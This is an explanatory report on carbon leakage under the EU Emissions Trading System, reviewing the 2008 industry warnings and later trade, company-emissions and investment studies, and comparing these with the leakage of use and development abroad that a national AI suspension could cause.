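# Carbon leakage, border carbon adjustments and the leakage of a national AI suspension

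## What leakage means for carbon and for an AI suspension

Carbon leakage occurs when regulating greenhouse gas emissions in one area causes emissions to rise elsewhere. If one country makes its steelworks pay for the carbon dioxide (CO2) they emit, and customers switch to steel from a country that does not, some of the emissions have moved instead of disappearing. The European Union, which runs one of the world's largest carbon markets, now addresses this problem with a charge at its border. A similar problem arises when a government suspends an artificial intelligence (AI) system, because the system's users may turn to a foreign one and its developers may take their work abroad. Economists have studied carbon leakage for two decades and have a unit and a formula for measuring it, whereas work on AI leakage has done little more than begin to define its terms.

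### Carbon markets and free allocation

A carbon market limits total emissions and lets firms trade the right to emit. In the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), which has applied to power stations and heavy industry since 2005, the authorities set a yearly cap and issue a matching number of allowances, each a permit to emit one tonne of CO2 or the equivalent in other gases. Each year, operators must surrender enough allowances to cover their emissions from the previous year. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell their surplus allowances to firms that can't. The allowance price is therefore the cost of emitting one more tonne. According to EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, the cap falls by 4.3% a year from 2024 to 2027 and by 4.4% a year after that. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, count 38 such markets worldwide, covering about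 23% of global emissions.

Firms buy allowances at auction or from each other, but many also receive some for free, mainly to keep production from moving abroad. The EU bases this free allocation on a benchmark, defined as the average emissions per unit of product of the 10% most efficient installations in a sector (European Commission, *Explore the basics of the EU ETS*). *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) gives the general rule as output times benchmark times an "assistance factor", which a regulator can raise for firms at risk of leaving. For example, a plant that makes 1 million tonnes of a product with a benchmark of 1.5 allowances per tonne and an assistance factor of 1 receives 1.5 million allowances. If it emits 1.8 million tonnes of CO2, it has to buy 300,000 allowances, compared with all 1.8 million under full auctioning. Because the allocation rises with output, the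 plant also has a reason to keep producing where it is.

In theory, free allowances don't weaken the incentive to cut emissions. A plant that saves a tonne can sell an allowance or avoid buying one, and either is worth the market price. Cameron and Baudry (2022), in *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment*, doubt that this holds in practice. They cite evidence that firms behave differently when they have to pay at auction, and they warn that free allowances can lock in high-carbon technology by making it cheap to put off large investments. The European Commission, in *The EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, values the allowances that the EU gave away between 2013 and 2025 at around €255 billion. Current law ends free allocation by 2034 for goods under the border charge. According to *EU ETS amendments* (Neder, 2026), a position paper summary from the climate group Sandbag, free allocation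 would increase under both the reform that the Commission proposed in July 2026 and the draft response from the European Parliament's rapporteur in September.

### The leakage rate

The standard formula appears in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), the survey of research by the UN's climate science panel:

leakage rate = rise in emissions abroad ÷ cut in emissions at home

Suppose a carbon price cuts emissions at home by 10 million tonnes but raises them abroad by 2 million tonnes. The leakage rate is 2 ÷ 10, or 20%, and world emissions fall by 8 million tonnes. At a leakage rate of 100%, world emissions would stay the same, and above 100% they would rise.

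How much leakage is too much is partly a political question. *Leakage in Climate Policy Discourse*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives the example of a policy that cuts domestic emissions by 100 tons. If emissions elsewhere rise by 95 tons as a result, the policy still reduces the total, but a policymaker would hardly find it attractive. If they rise by 20 or 30 tons, most of the benefit remains, yet a debate that focuses on the absolute amount of leakage can still defeat the policy.

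The leakage rate is hard to establish because both numbers in the formula have to be effects of the policy. Foreign steel output may grow because foreign cities are growing, and energy prices move for many reasons. Researchers therefore need to estimate what emissions would have been without the policy, at home and abroad. Ex-ante studies do this with a model before the policy takes effect, while ex-post studies use data from afterwards, for instance by comparing regulated firms with similar unregulated ones. Ex-ante studies have usually produced higher leakage rates than ex-post studies.

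The formula also counts carbon, not production. If all of a country's steelmaking moves from mills that release 2 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel to foreign mills that release 2.4 tonnes, the leakage rate for that steel is 120%. If the foreign mills release 0.5 tonnes, the rate is 25%, even though the country has lost the whole industry. Resources for the Future observes that policy debates often treat lost production and carbon leakage as the same thing, which lets people justify measures on environmental grounds when the real aim is to protect domestic industry.

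### The channels of carbon leakage

**Lost market share.** A carbon price raises the cost of producing at home. A firm can pass the cost on to its customers and risk losing some of them to foreign rivals, or absorb it and earn less on every sale. Foreign producers then make and emit more. The danger is greatest for goods that take a lot of energy to make and cross borders easily. In 2008 the *Thirty-Third Report* of the House of Lords' Select Committee on European Union recorded the argument that aluminium was more at risk than cement because it is lighter to transport. Firms can also bear the cost indirectly, when their suppliers of electricity or raw materials pay for carbon and raise their prices.

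**Investment abroad.** A company may keep its old plant running and build the next one somewhere without a carbon price. The German Environment Agency (2018) distinguishes this change in production capacity from a shift in production volumes. Capacity shifts more slowly because factories are hard to move. In *Approaches to Carbon Leakage in Carbon Pricing Policies* (2025), the agency stresses that many other factors also affect where companies build. So a country could lose little trade in the first years of a carbon price even as companies choose to build their new plants elsewhere.

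**Cheaper fossil fuel elsewhere.** When a large economy burns less coal, oil and gas, world demand falls, which lowers the price and leads buyers in other countries to use more. This can happen without any factory moving or any competition between the firms involved. The size of the effect depends mostly on how fuel producers react. There is little leakage if they cut output when the price drops, because the price then recovers, but if they keep producing, the fuel is burned elsewhere. In most of the economic models that Cameron and Baudry review, this channel causes more leakage than competition between firms does. They knew of no direct test, since European demand for fossil fuel had not yet fallen far enough to provide one. The closest they found was in the US, where coal producers sold abroad what they could no longer sell at home after cheap shale gas displaced coal in power stations.

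**Spread of clean technology.** The last channel works in the opposite direction. A carbon price gives firms a reason to develop and adopt cleaner methods. Firms in other countries may then adopt those methods even without a carbon price, which reduces emissions there too. If the 10-million-tonne cut at home came with a fall of half a million tonnes abroad, the leakage rate would be −5%. There is good evidence that a carbon price encourages innovation, but little that the innovation reduces emissions abroad. One of the studies in Cameron and Baudry's review found that the EU ETS raised low-carbon patenting and research spending by 20–30% among the UK firms it covered, relative to firms it did not. But only 22% of the transfers of green inventions from rich countries went outside the rich world, and three-quarters of those went to China. Cameron and Baudry found no studies on whether the inventions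 then reduced emissions in the receiving countries.

Chen and colleagues also list changes in income, which alter what people in other countries consume, and "internal leakage", in which emissions shift from covered to uncovered firms within the regulated area.

### What a border adjustment can reach

A border adjustment is a charge on imports that matches what domestic producers pay under a national or regional policy. The EU's version, the Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM), applies to selected carbon-intensive goods and is gradually replacing free allocation for them. It is meant to make a tonne of steel sold in Europe bear the same carbon cost wherever it was made, while European producers still face the full price of their emissions.

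The border charge directly counters the loss of market share, but only in the home market. A European steelmaker that sells in Brazil still pays for its carbon, and its rivals there may not. The German Environment Agency mentions rebates for exporters, or continued free allocation for the exported share, as possible remedies, but cautions that designing one that complies with world trade rules is not easy. The charge should also discourage companies from building plants abroad mainly to serve the home market, since importers would have to pay it on those plants' products. It would not discourage them from building plants abroad to serve other markets.

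Neither a border adjustment nor free allocation addresses the world price of fuel, but Cameron and Baudry suggest that threatening a carbon tariff could do so indirectly. In a game-theory model they discuss, the threat pushes other governments to regulate emissions themselves, especially when a large group of countries makes it, and wider regulation would hold down fuel demand everywhere. They also think a border charge based on each producer's actual emissions might encourage foreign exporters to use cleaner technology, but they found no research on this.

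### Two forms of AI suspension leakage

An AI suspension is a government order that stops the provision of a class of AI systems within its jurisdiction. AI suspension leakage is the use or development of AI that moves to foreign providers because of such an order. Use and development should be treated separately because they move at different speeds and leave different evidence.

**Users turning to foreign services.** A company that loses access to an AI system can do without, switch to a domestic system that the order does not cover, subscribe to a foreign service, or run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and use on their own or rented computers. Switching to a permitted domestic system is closer to internal leakage. Switching to a foreign service is the clear case of AI suspension leakage, and it could begin within days because it doesn't require building a factory.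 Foreign customers can also switch if the order cuts them off. An article in Lawfare on the US export controls of 2026 argues that a sudden loss of access teaches foreign governments and businesses to look for alternatives, and that the most available ones are Chinese or open-source. It notes that Singapore's national model already builds on Qwen, a Chinese model family. That example is evidence that substitutes exist, but not that the controls led anyone to choose them.

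One could measure this form of leakage in tokens, the units of text that AI models read and write and that providers bill for. As in the carbon formula, the rate would be the rise in tokens that users buy from foreign providers divided by the fall in tokens from the suspended systems, counting only changes caused by the order. If a suspension removed 10 trillion tokens a month and foreign services gained 3 trillion as a result, the rate would be 30%. Calculating it would require usage records by provider and user location from before and after the order, and an estimate of how fast foreign services would have grown anyway. In a rapidly expanding market, that estimate could easily be the largest source of error.

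Two further problems have no simple solution. First, an open-weight model on a private computer produces no bill, and download numbers are a poor guide to how much people use it. If the model comes from a foreign developer but runs in a domestic data centre, someone also has to decide whether the use counts as having gone abroad. Second, a token from a weak model may carry much less of the risk that prompted the suspension than a token from a strong one, whereas a tonne of CO2 does the same damage wherever it comes from. A useful measure would therefore need to weight tokens by capability or risk.

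One form of leakage is **AI development moving abroad**, including training runs, research staff and investment in data centres. A domestic company might open a laboratory in another country, or a foreign competitor might expand because the suspension has weakened its rival. The article *AI regulation* describes how host governments could encourage this by agreeing to regulate lightly in return for a share of companies' gains from relocating. Staff may be fairly mobile. Lawfare cites a count in which over two-thirds of the leading AI researchers based in the US had trained in another country.

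Measuring leakage in development would require data on the computing power that developers use for training in each country, where researchers take jobs, where companies make new investments, and how soon a foreign developer offers a system comparable to the suspended one. Each would again need a comparison with what would have happened without the order. As with carbon investment, the effect could take years to show. Users who switch to a foreign provider could also contribute to it, since the money they pay can finance that provider's next model. A low rate of leakage in use shortly after a suspension would therefore not rule out a large shift in development later.

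### Carbon markets as a model for AI

*What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, a February 2026 World Economic Forum article by Christoph, proposes tradable permits for computing power, or "compute". A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes, cap the total compute available for them in a given period, and require developers to hold permits for what they use. Independent evaluations would set a risk multiplier. For example, a run of 100 units would require 80 permits from a developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.8, but 150 from one with weak safeguards and a multiplier of 1.5. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

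Compute appeals to Christoph because it is a physical quantity that cloud providers already meter and bill, whereas judgements about a model's capabilities are partly subjective. But Christoph also cautions against pushing the analogy too far, writing that "Compute is not harm", and expects disputes over which training runs count as high-stakes. Christoph also expects developers to try to split their work into pieces that stay below the threshold, but does not list relocation to another country among the difficulties.

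Bornstein and Bedi propose capping the power that companies use to run AI models for customers, but not the power used for training, to make AI more efficient and less polluting. They suspect that companies would move abroad if they had to buy their allowances, which they call "AI leakage", and propose free allocation to prevent it. Their term is narrower than AI suspension leakage because it covers companies that leave to avoid a cost, but not users who look for a replacement. They do not measure how many companies would leave.

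Both schemes put a price on AI activity. A developer that values a training run highly enough can buy the permits and go ahead, and a regulator worried about relocation can reduce developers' costs by giving them some permits free. A suspension forbids the activity, so there are no permits to sell or give away. It also creates no domestic price that could be used to set the rate of a border adjustment.

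## The EU carbon market: industry's warnings and measured trade

In autumn 2008 the EU was setting the rules of its carbon market for 2013 to 2020. Industrial plants had received most of their allowances for free since 2005. The European Commission now wanted them to buy an increasing share at auction, reaching 100% by 2020. Cement and chemical producers warned that this would drive much of their production out of Europe. Economists have since looked for signs of such a shift in trade statistics and company emissions, and most have found none. Their results don't prove the producers wrong, because the warnings assumed full auctioning, which did not happen.

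### The warnings of 2008

Cembureau, the European cement association, made the most drastic forecast. Its chief executive, Jean-Marie Chandelle, told a press conference that auctioning all emission allowances in 2020, at a price of €35 per tonne of CO2, would end EU production of clinker, the heated limestone that makes up about three-quarters of cement and causes most of its emissions. Construction Briefing's *Cembureau concerns over carbon trading plans* (2008) reports an expected loss of 40,000 direct jobs and €4.2 billion of value added a year. Chandelle also predicted that global emissions would rise, which implies a leakage rate above 100%. His reason was that European plants had done more than others to reduce their emissions.

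HeidelbergCement, which had 36 cement plants in the EU, estimated its extra costs at up to €920 million a year from 2013. Its chairman, Bernd Scheifele, said that if the company had to close its 12 German plants, it could replace them with two new ones in China for €300 million and ship cement to Europe. According to Construction Briefing's *Heidelberg attacks EU carbon trading plans* (2008), the company relied on studies by the consultancies McKinsey and the Boston Consulting Group, which expected the cost of allowances to make EU cement 50% to 100% less price-competitive by 2020.

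Other trade associations used the same consultancies. The British Cement Association cited Boston Consulting Group research when it warned that importing cement would become cheaper than making it in the UK, with the loss of more than 6,000 jobs (CemNet's *UK cement firms in CO2 pricing fears* (2008)). McKinsey's study for the German cement industry, a little less sweeping than Cembureau's forecast, concluded that imports would replace at least half of German clinker production under full auctioning (CPI Worldwide's *Cement industry faces extinction if CO2 certificates are auctioned off*).

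Chemical industry employers and unions jointly warned that the new rules would raise production costs by 10–35% and cost the industry an extra €1 billion in 2013 and €1.8 billion in 2020. Those sums assumed a price of €30 per tonne, when allowances were trading at about €22. Reinhard Reibsch, who led the European federation of mining, chemical and energy unions, added that the cement and paper industries could almost disappear from Europe (C&I's *Carbon trading will hurt EU industry competitiveness* (2008)).

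These groups were all trying to influence the European Parliament's vote, due on 17 December. Cembureau wanted the directive to include criteria that would recognise cement as vulnerable to leakage, and Reibsch wanted the EU to base allocations on benchmarks for the best available technology. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for caution about their numbers, but their reasoning could still be sound. Producing a tonne of cement releases around 650 kg of CO2, according to *Understanding the impacts and limitations of the current instrument mix in detail* (Branger and Quirion, 2013). At €35 per tonne of CO2, a producer that had to buy every allowance would pay about €23 per tonne of cement, which is a lot for a product with a low value for its weight.

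### Why the forecasts remain untested

The EU adopted rules close to what the industries had requested. From 2013, plants in sectors it judged to be at risk of leakage received free allowances for 100% of their benchmark, while other industries saw their free share shrink. By the end of 2009, according to CE Delft (2013), 60% of industrial sectors, including cement and steel, had qualified as at risk, and they accounted for 95% of industrial emissions.

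The price also stayed far below the forecasts for years. *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System* (Kuusi and Wang, 2022) reports that an allowance cost only about €3 in 2013. The chemical industry had forecast a cost of €1 billion for that year at €30 per allowance, but at €3 the same number of allowances would have cost €100 million. By January 2022 the price had reached about €80, more than twice the level at which Cembureau had expected clinker production to end, but cement makers were still receiving free allowances.

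One piece of evidence suggests that free allocation was not what saved these industries. In a 2021 working paper described by Kuusi and Wang, Ulmer compared sectors that only just qualified for free allowances with sectors that had to buy theirs, and found that free allocation had made little difference to trade. This finding is about borderline sectors, and it is much weaker evidence about cement, which emits far more CO2 relative to its value than a typical borderline product.

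The studies of the EU carbon market therefore measure the effect of a moderate, fluctuating carbon price on firms that received most of their allowances free. They can't show what full auctioning at €35 would have done.

### Net imports of cement and steel

In *Carbon Leakage and Competitiveness of Cement and Steel Industries*, Branger, Quirion and Chevallier (2016) found no significant effect of the carbon price on Europe's net imports (imports minus exports) of cement and steel, the two manufacturing sectors with the highest emissions. If the carbon market had made these industries uncompetitive, net imports should have risen.

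The 2013 report by Branger and Quirion starts from a simple model in which producers in Europe and elsewhere sell an identical good at one world price. Each region's cost of making an extra tonne rises as it produces more, and the carbon price adds a cost only in Europe. Production then shifts abroad until an extra tonne costs the same in both places. The shift equals the added carbon cost per tonne of product divided by the sum of the slopes of the two cost curves. If costs rise steeply as foreign plants expand, little production moves.

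The model leads to an equation that the authors could estimate:

net imports = constant + a × carbon price + b × demand in Europe + c × demand abroad + error

Leakage would show up as a positive value of a. Under the model, b should be positive because a construction boom in Europe draws in imports, and c should be negative because a boom elsewhere absorbs the output of foreign plants.

The researchers used monthly trade data for the 27 EU countries from January 1999 to December 2012. Of the 168 observations, 108 came from the years with a carbon price. They used the price of allowances for delivery about a year ahead, because the price for immediate delivery collapsed in 2007, and they allowed three months for a price change to affect trade. They measured demand with indices of European construction and industrial output, and of industrial output in Brazil, Russia, India, China and South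 Africa. Each month's trade resembles the month before, so an ordinary regression could have produced a false correlation. They used two methods that correct for this and got consistent results.

Demand explained much of the change in net imports. A 10-point rise in the European construction index was associated with about 3 million tonnes a year of extra net cement imports, and a 10-point rise in industrial output with about 9 million tonnes of steel. The timing also fits badly with leakage, because net imports of both products peaked in 2007, when the price of allowances for immediate delivery was very low and European industry was booming. As of 2013, Europe had been a net exporter of cement since mid-2008.

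This design compares the same industries in months of high and low carbon prices. It has no comparison group of similar but unregulated producers, so it relies on the demand indices to account for everything else that moved trade. It could also miss a modest effect. The EU made about 180 million tonnes of steel in 2011, so losing 1% of its output to foreign producers would have added less than 2 million tonnes to net imports. Steel net imports had fallen by more than 33 million tonnes within a few years, from their 2007 peak to below zero.

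The null result has two other limitations. First, it depends on the assumption that producers value free allowances at their market price. Branger and Quirion acknowledge that if producers counted only the allowances they had to buy, the carbon price could have had no effect, because both sectors had received more free allowances than they needed. Second, the carbon market seems to have reduced cement emissions in the EU only slightly, which left little that could leak. Branger and Quirion put the cut at perhaps 2%, mainly because producers replaced some clinker with other materials.

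Even that cut can be interpreted differently. Kettner and colleagues, whose work Branger and Quirion review, attributed a fall in the carbon intensity of European cement and lime to higher clinker imports, which would be leakage. Branger and Quirion had longer data series and emissions data that covered clinker production but not lime, which is a good reason to prefer their account. But their account concerns short-run trade, and they say they cannot draw conclusions about where companies built new capacity.

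### Trade across manufacturing

Cement and steel could be exceptions, so other researchers have studied manufacturing as a whole. In *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan (2017) compared sectors that bore different carbon costs. If the market caused leakage, imports should have grown most in the sectors where it raised costs most. They measured trade by value and by embedded carbon, the emissions released in making the goods, and used four measures of how strictly the policy affected each sector. They found no evidence of leakage in Europe's net trade or in flows between pairs of countries.

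In an early version of *Has the European Emissions Trading System Induced Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, Naegele and Zaklan calculated that the cost of embedded carbon ranged from 0.1% to 50% of a product's price, a wide enough range to compare sectors meaningfully. They found no statistical link between that cost and imports, including in regressions that compared each sector with itself in other years.

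The weakness is that the trade database covered only 2004, 2007 and 2011, as Kuusi and Wang point out. In 2004 the carbon market had not yet opened, in 2007 the price of allowances for immediate delivery collapsed, and 2011 followed a deep recession. Data from three years can reveal a large and lasting change in trade, but could easily miss a small shift or one that began late.

Kuusi and Wang found leakage in data on 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies and the distance between them, to compare how trade changed for countries and sectors inside and outside the carbon market. They estimated that the market had made the EU's imports 4% more carbon-intensive. The value of imports from countries outside the market also rose somewhat. The carbon intensity of EU exports fell, which suggests that European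 producers were becoming cleaner.

A 4% rise in the carbon intensity of imports is evidence of some leakage, but the leakage rate also depends on how much the policy cut emissions at home. Suppose imports would have embodied 100 million tonnes of CO2 without the policy. If their volume stayed the same, a 4% higher intensity would add 4 million tonnes. The leakage rate would be 10% if the policy had cut domestic emissions by 40 million tonnes, and 40% if it had cut them by 10 million.

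It also depends on separating the carbon market's effect from those of other changes in world trade. Aichele and Felbermayr's earlier study of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set emission targets for rich countries, shows how difficult this is. They estimated that the treaty cut domestic emissions in participating countries by about 7% but raised their net imports of embedded carbon by about 14%, leaving the carbon footprint of their consumption unchanged. Branger and Quirion calculate that this implies a leakage rate of about 100%. But they note that China joined the World Trade Organization just as most rich countries were ratifying the treaty, and China accounted for most of the extra carbon imports. Also, the countries with serious policies for heavy industry were those in the EU carbon market, and EU membership was not associated with higher carbon imports. Kuusi and Wang study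 the carbon market directly, but they use a similar framework over a longer period, so their result deserves some of the same caution.

In *Partner Selection and the EU ETS*, a more recent gravity study, De Santis, Guerriero and colleagues examined trade from 1995 to 2020. They estimated that imports between members of the carbon market rose by 11–33% relative to non-participants, with no net effect on exports, which is not easy to reconcile with leakage. They suggest that a shared carbon price reduces regulatory uncertainty and makes members more attractive to each other as trading partners. However, almost all members of the carbon market also belong to the EU, so the estimate's reliability depends on how well the study separates the effects of the carbon price from those of the single market.

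### Emissions inside multinational companies

Trade statistics cannot show whether a particular company has moved its emissions. Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies*, using figures from the Carbon Disclosure Project (CDP), a non-profit organisation that asks companies to report their emissions by region. Their sample contained 1,122 multinationals from 2007 to 2014, of which 261 owned at least one plant in the EU carbon market. The researchers expected leakage to be easiest to find among multinationals because a company that already operates on several continents can move production without building a factory.

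For each company and year, they calculated the European share of its emissions:

European share = emissions in Europe ÷ (emissions in Europe + emissions elsewhere)

A company that emits 6 million tonnes in Europe and 4 million elsewhere has a European share of 60%. If it moves half a million tonnes of emissions abroad, the share falls to 55%. The researchers tested whether the share fell faster in regulated companies than in unregulated ones. Companies in the same European sectors can be unregulated because the market exempts plants below certain sizes. Using the share removes the effect of anything that changes a company's emissions by the same proportion everywhere, such as a global fall in demand for its products.

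None of the differences they found was statistically significant. In the full set of companies, the share fell by 0.4 percentage points a year more for regulated firms, while in the narrower samples it tended to rise slightly. The results were similar for manufacturers and for companies whose foreign operations were in countries with weak climate policies.

In the main comparison, regulated companies emitted an average of 5.7 million tonnes a year in Europe, while unregulated ones emitted only 0.07 million. To account for this difference, the researchers studied changes in emissions instead of levels and repeated the test on more similar companies, such as those that already had emissions both inside and outside Europe. They also checked the companies' self-reported figures for Europe, which closely matched the verified emissions in the EU's official register, with a correlation of 0.88.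 Multinationals that answered the CDP survey were larger than those that did not, but their emissions grew at a similar rate.

#### How much leakage the study could have missed

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues calculated the largest effect that their test could not reject, which makes their null result more informative than most. Depending on the sample, this was an extra fall of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year in the European share for regulated companies. They converted this into tonnes and found that leakage could account for at most 6.4% to 14.4% of the cuts that regulated companies made in Europe between 2008 and 2014.

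The ceiling of 14.4% could be too high or too low. The calculation counts every relative fall in the European share as relocation, even if emissions elsewhere did not rise, which inflates the result. But it also divides by all the cuts the companies made in Europe, whereas a leakage rate should include only cuts caused by the policy. If the carbon market caused half of them, the ceiling would be about 29%.

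The study's estimates in tonnes are even less conclusive about leakage. Regulated companies cut their European emissions by 0.515 million tonnes a year more than other companies did, or 8.7% of their average. Their emissions outside Europe rose by 0.107 million tonnes, about a fifth of the European cut, though the rise was not statistically significant. The published figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.27 million tonnes to a rise of about 0.48 million, which would offset most of the European cut. The evidence against substantial leakage therefore comes mainly from the test based on shares.

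The researchers also tested for leakage using the fall in the allowance price from €24 in 2008 to €4 in 2013. If carbon costs were pushing emissions abroad, companies should have moved more when the price was high, especially those with plants in lightly regulated countries. One regression did associate higher prices with a falling European share, but only among companies whose foreign operations were in countries with stricter policies, which is the opposite of the pattern leakage would produce.

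The study uses only data from within companies, so it cannot detect a European firm losing customers to an unrelated foreign rival, which was the main danger in Cembureau's forecast of rising imports. It also does not cover the market's first two years, although the researchers argue that a generous cap and low prices gave companies little reason to move then.

#### The Commission's list of sectors at risk

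Dechezleprêtre and colleagues separately tested manufacturers in sectors that the European Commission considers at risk of carbon leakage and found no effect there either. The Commission's list of these sectors determines which industrial companies receive the most free allowances. A sector qualifies if its carbon intensity, its trade intensity, or both exceed set thresholds. These criteria measure exposure to leakage rather than leakage that has occurred.

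Cement and steel show how much the sectors on the list can differ. Cement is very carbon-intensive, but only 3.8% of the world's output crossed a border in 2011. Steel is less carbon-intensive but traded much more, with 31% of finished products crossing a border. Several studies reviewed by Chen and colleagues criticise such risk measures for overlooking differences between sectors and regions, or practical obstacles such as transport costs. A low threshold can therefore protect sectors that were never likely to leave. The null result for the listed sectors is also hard to interpret, because being listed gave them free allowances.

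### What the pooled results show

Because so many findings are small or insignificant, researchers have combined them. Verde's survey, *The impact of the EU emissions trading system on competitiveness*, found that studies most often reported no significant harm to firms' competitiveness, with some exceptions for foreign investment. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola followed in February 2026 with a systematic review, which follows a search plan set in advance, and a meta-analysis, which calculates an average across studies.

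The reviewers searched two academic databases in May 2024 and retrieved 1,767 records, including duplicates. After screening, 79 studies remained, 41 of them model forecasts and 38 measurements of what had happened. The reviewers then checked the 38 measurements for bias, for example from a poorly chosen comparison group, and excluded those with a medium or high risk. That left 64 studies, 23 of them measurements. The review covers carbon markets worldwide, although most of the evidence comes from the EU, the US and China.

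For trade in goods, the average effect was 0.03, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.09. The reviewers converted the results to percentage changes before combining them. If 0.03 is a proportion, as is usual for such regressions, the carbon market raised the trade measure by about 3%. The interval then runs from a 3% fall to a 9% rise, which is compatible with no effect and also with a larger effect than Kuusi and Wang found. Like their result, this is a change in trade, not a leakage rate.

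The average is based on 13 estimates from only three studies. Estimates from the same study share data and many assumptions, so the 13 are not independent tests. They also differ in what they measure, with some covering the value of trade and others its carbon content. Of the three studies, only the published version of Kuusi and Wang's reported leakage.

The average estimate for transfers within companies was 0.04, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. It combines four studies whose findings differed. Two studies of China's pilot carbon markets found that regulated firms had shifted emissions to unregulated sister companies. One study of Japan found that companies covered by the Tokyo and Saitama markets had also reduced emissions at their unregulated sites. Only the study by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues covered the EU market. Its separate result is more useful for a question about Europe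 than an average that includes Chinese and Japanese firms under different rules.

The Chen review also covered only journal articles in English, which leaves out government reports and unpublished work. A larger problem is that most of the underlying trade studies cover the first three phases of the EU market, up to 2020, when free allocation protected the most vulnerable industries.

That protection is now ending for goods under the EU's border charge. According to Frontier Economics (2026), the chemical industry and several member states have responded by proposing to slow the rise in the carbon price, keep free allocation for longer or, at the extreme, abandon the carbon market. If the phase-out goes ahead, cement makers will for the first time have to pay for all their emissions, as Cembureau's forecast assumed. Importers will then also face a carbon charge, which the 2008 scenario did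 not include.

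## The EU carbon market: investment abroad and why leakage stayed small

Trade figures and the emissions of multinational companies show little leakage from the EU carbon market up to 2020, but studies of investment are less reassuring. Some companies in the market opened more subsidiaries outside Europe than similar companies that did not have to buy allowances, or produced more in the subsidiaries they already had. A few other studies link European climate policy to rising emissions elsewhere. Most of this evidence counts investments instead of tonnes of CO2, or measures something other than the carbon market. The evidence still matters because investment shifts more slowly than trade, and several of the conditions that may have kept leakage small are now changing.

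### Where regulated companies invested

*Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?* (Koch and Basse Mama, 2019) used confidential Bundesbank records of foreign investment to compare German multinationals in the carbon market with similar ones whose plants were slightly too small for it. The estimated average effect on regulated companies' investment outside the EU was −0.2%, but the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.16. If the researchers measured investment in logarithms, as is usual, the 95% range runs from a fall of about 27% to a rise of about 37%.

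Koch and Basse Mama did find that a small number of companies with relatively little capital tied up in plants increased their investment outside the EU by 52%, give or take 47 percentage points. Regulated companies as a whole also had 28% more affiliates outside the EU than they would otherwise have had, give or take 24 points. Koch and Basse Mama think the companies may have been preparing to relocate. That is plausible, though companies also open foreign affiliates to sell and service their products.

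The companies that invested more abroad belonged to fairly clean industries such as mechanical engineering, according to *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy* (2019), a press release from MCC, Koch's research institute in Berlin. They produced 3% of Germany's emissions under the carbon market, so 97% of those emissions would have stayed even if all of these companies had left.

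This method needs a comparable unregulated company for each regulated one, but a giant steelworks has no unregulated counterpart. Cameron and Garrone (2024), in *Carbon intensity and corporate performance*, note that researchers who used such comparisons had to leave out the largest industrial firms, so these studies reveal least about the companies with the most emissions to move.

Borghesi, Franco and Marin (2020), in *Outward Foreign Direct Investment Patterns of Italian Firms*, followed about 22,000 Italian manufacturers (Chen and colleagues mistakenly call them French) before the carbon market opened and during its first two phases, which ended in 2012. They found that the market had only a weak effect on the number of new subsidiaries in countries outside it, but a larger effect on production in foreign subsidiaries, especially in sectors that trade heavily. *Outward Foreign Direct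 Investments Patterns of Italian Firms in the EU ETS* (Marin, 2016), an earlier version with about 59,000 firms, found that firms' presence abroad did not increase on average, but did increase in sectors exposed to international competition.

The Italian and German results both suggest that some companies responded, but they don't corroborate each other on how. In Germany the number of affiliates grew while the average amount invested did not, whereas in Italy the number hardly changed and production abroad grew.

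*Environmental policy and investment location* (D'Arcangelo and Galeotti, 2025) models how a firm chooses its production methods and the country for its next investment. It uses firm-level data to estimate how a country's carbon price changes the probability that the firm invests there. A firm that uses a lot of energy, or can't easily switch to cleaner fuel, has to buy more allowances and is therefore more likely to invest outside the carbon market. The working-paper version (Galeotti and D'Arcangelo, 2022) estimates that the total diverted investment was small. D'Arcangelo's earlier *Environmental Policy and Investment Location Decisions* found that dirtier firms had increased their investment outside the market, but only where the investments were sizeable.

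This conflicts with the German study, in which the companies that moved had low emissions. The disagreement matters for leakage because a cement maker takes far more emissions with it than a mechanical engineering firm does. The results may differ because Koch and Basse Mama asked whether regulated companies invested more abroad than similar unregulated ones, while D'Arcangelo and Galeotti asked where a company puts its capacity once it has decided to invest. Heavy industry could invest rarely and still be sensitive to carbon prices when it does.

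Evidence from the market's stricter third phase (2013–2020) is also mixed. *The pollution haven effect and investment leakage*, published in *Economics Letters*, compares multinationals in the carbon market by how inefficiently they use carbon and how much regulatory pressure they face. Unlike studies of the earlier phases, it finds leakage of both investment and emissions. But *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?*, a 2024 article by the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, found no significant evidence that German companies had responded to stricter rules by moving production to countries with weaker ones. High emitters already had an unusually large presence outside Europe before the reforms. Since 2014, companies that operate mainly in Europe have cut emissions more than companies in the same sector with large investments elsewhere. Multinationals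 may be using their foreign plants to avoid cutting emissions, or the two groups may differ in other ways.

### The pooled investment effect

Chen and colleagues combined 25 estimates from four investment studies and found an average effect of 1.07 (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.59). They conclude from this that companies respond to carbon markets more through investment than through trade.

These studies measure the number and value of investments, not tonnes of CO2, so the pooled estimate of 1.07 is not a leakage rate of 107%. If a company goes from 10 foreign subsidiaries to 20 by opening sales offices, emissions abroad will hardly change. If it opens steel mills instead, leakage depends on how much they emit, how much European production they replace, and how far the policy cut emissions in Europe, none of which the pooled estimate measures.

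The 1.07 figure is also a poor guide to Europe, because the investment studies in the review cover China's pilot carbon markets as well as the EU, and some of the Chinese investment went to other regions of China. If 1.07 is a proportion, investment outside the regulated area more than doubled, which is far more than either increase in the German study.

### Studies that found emissions rising elsewhere

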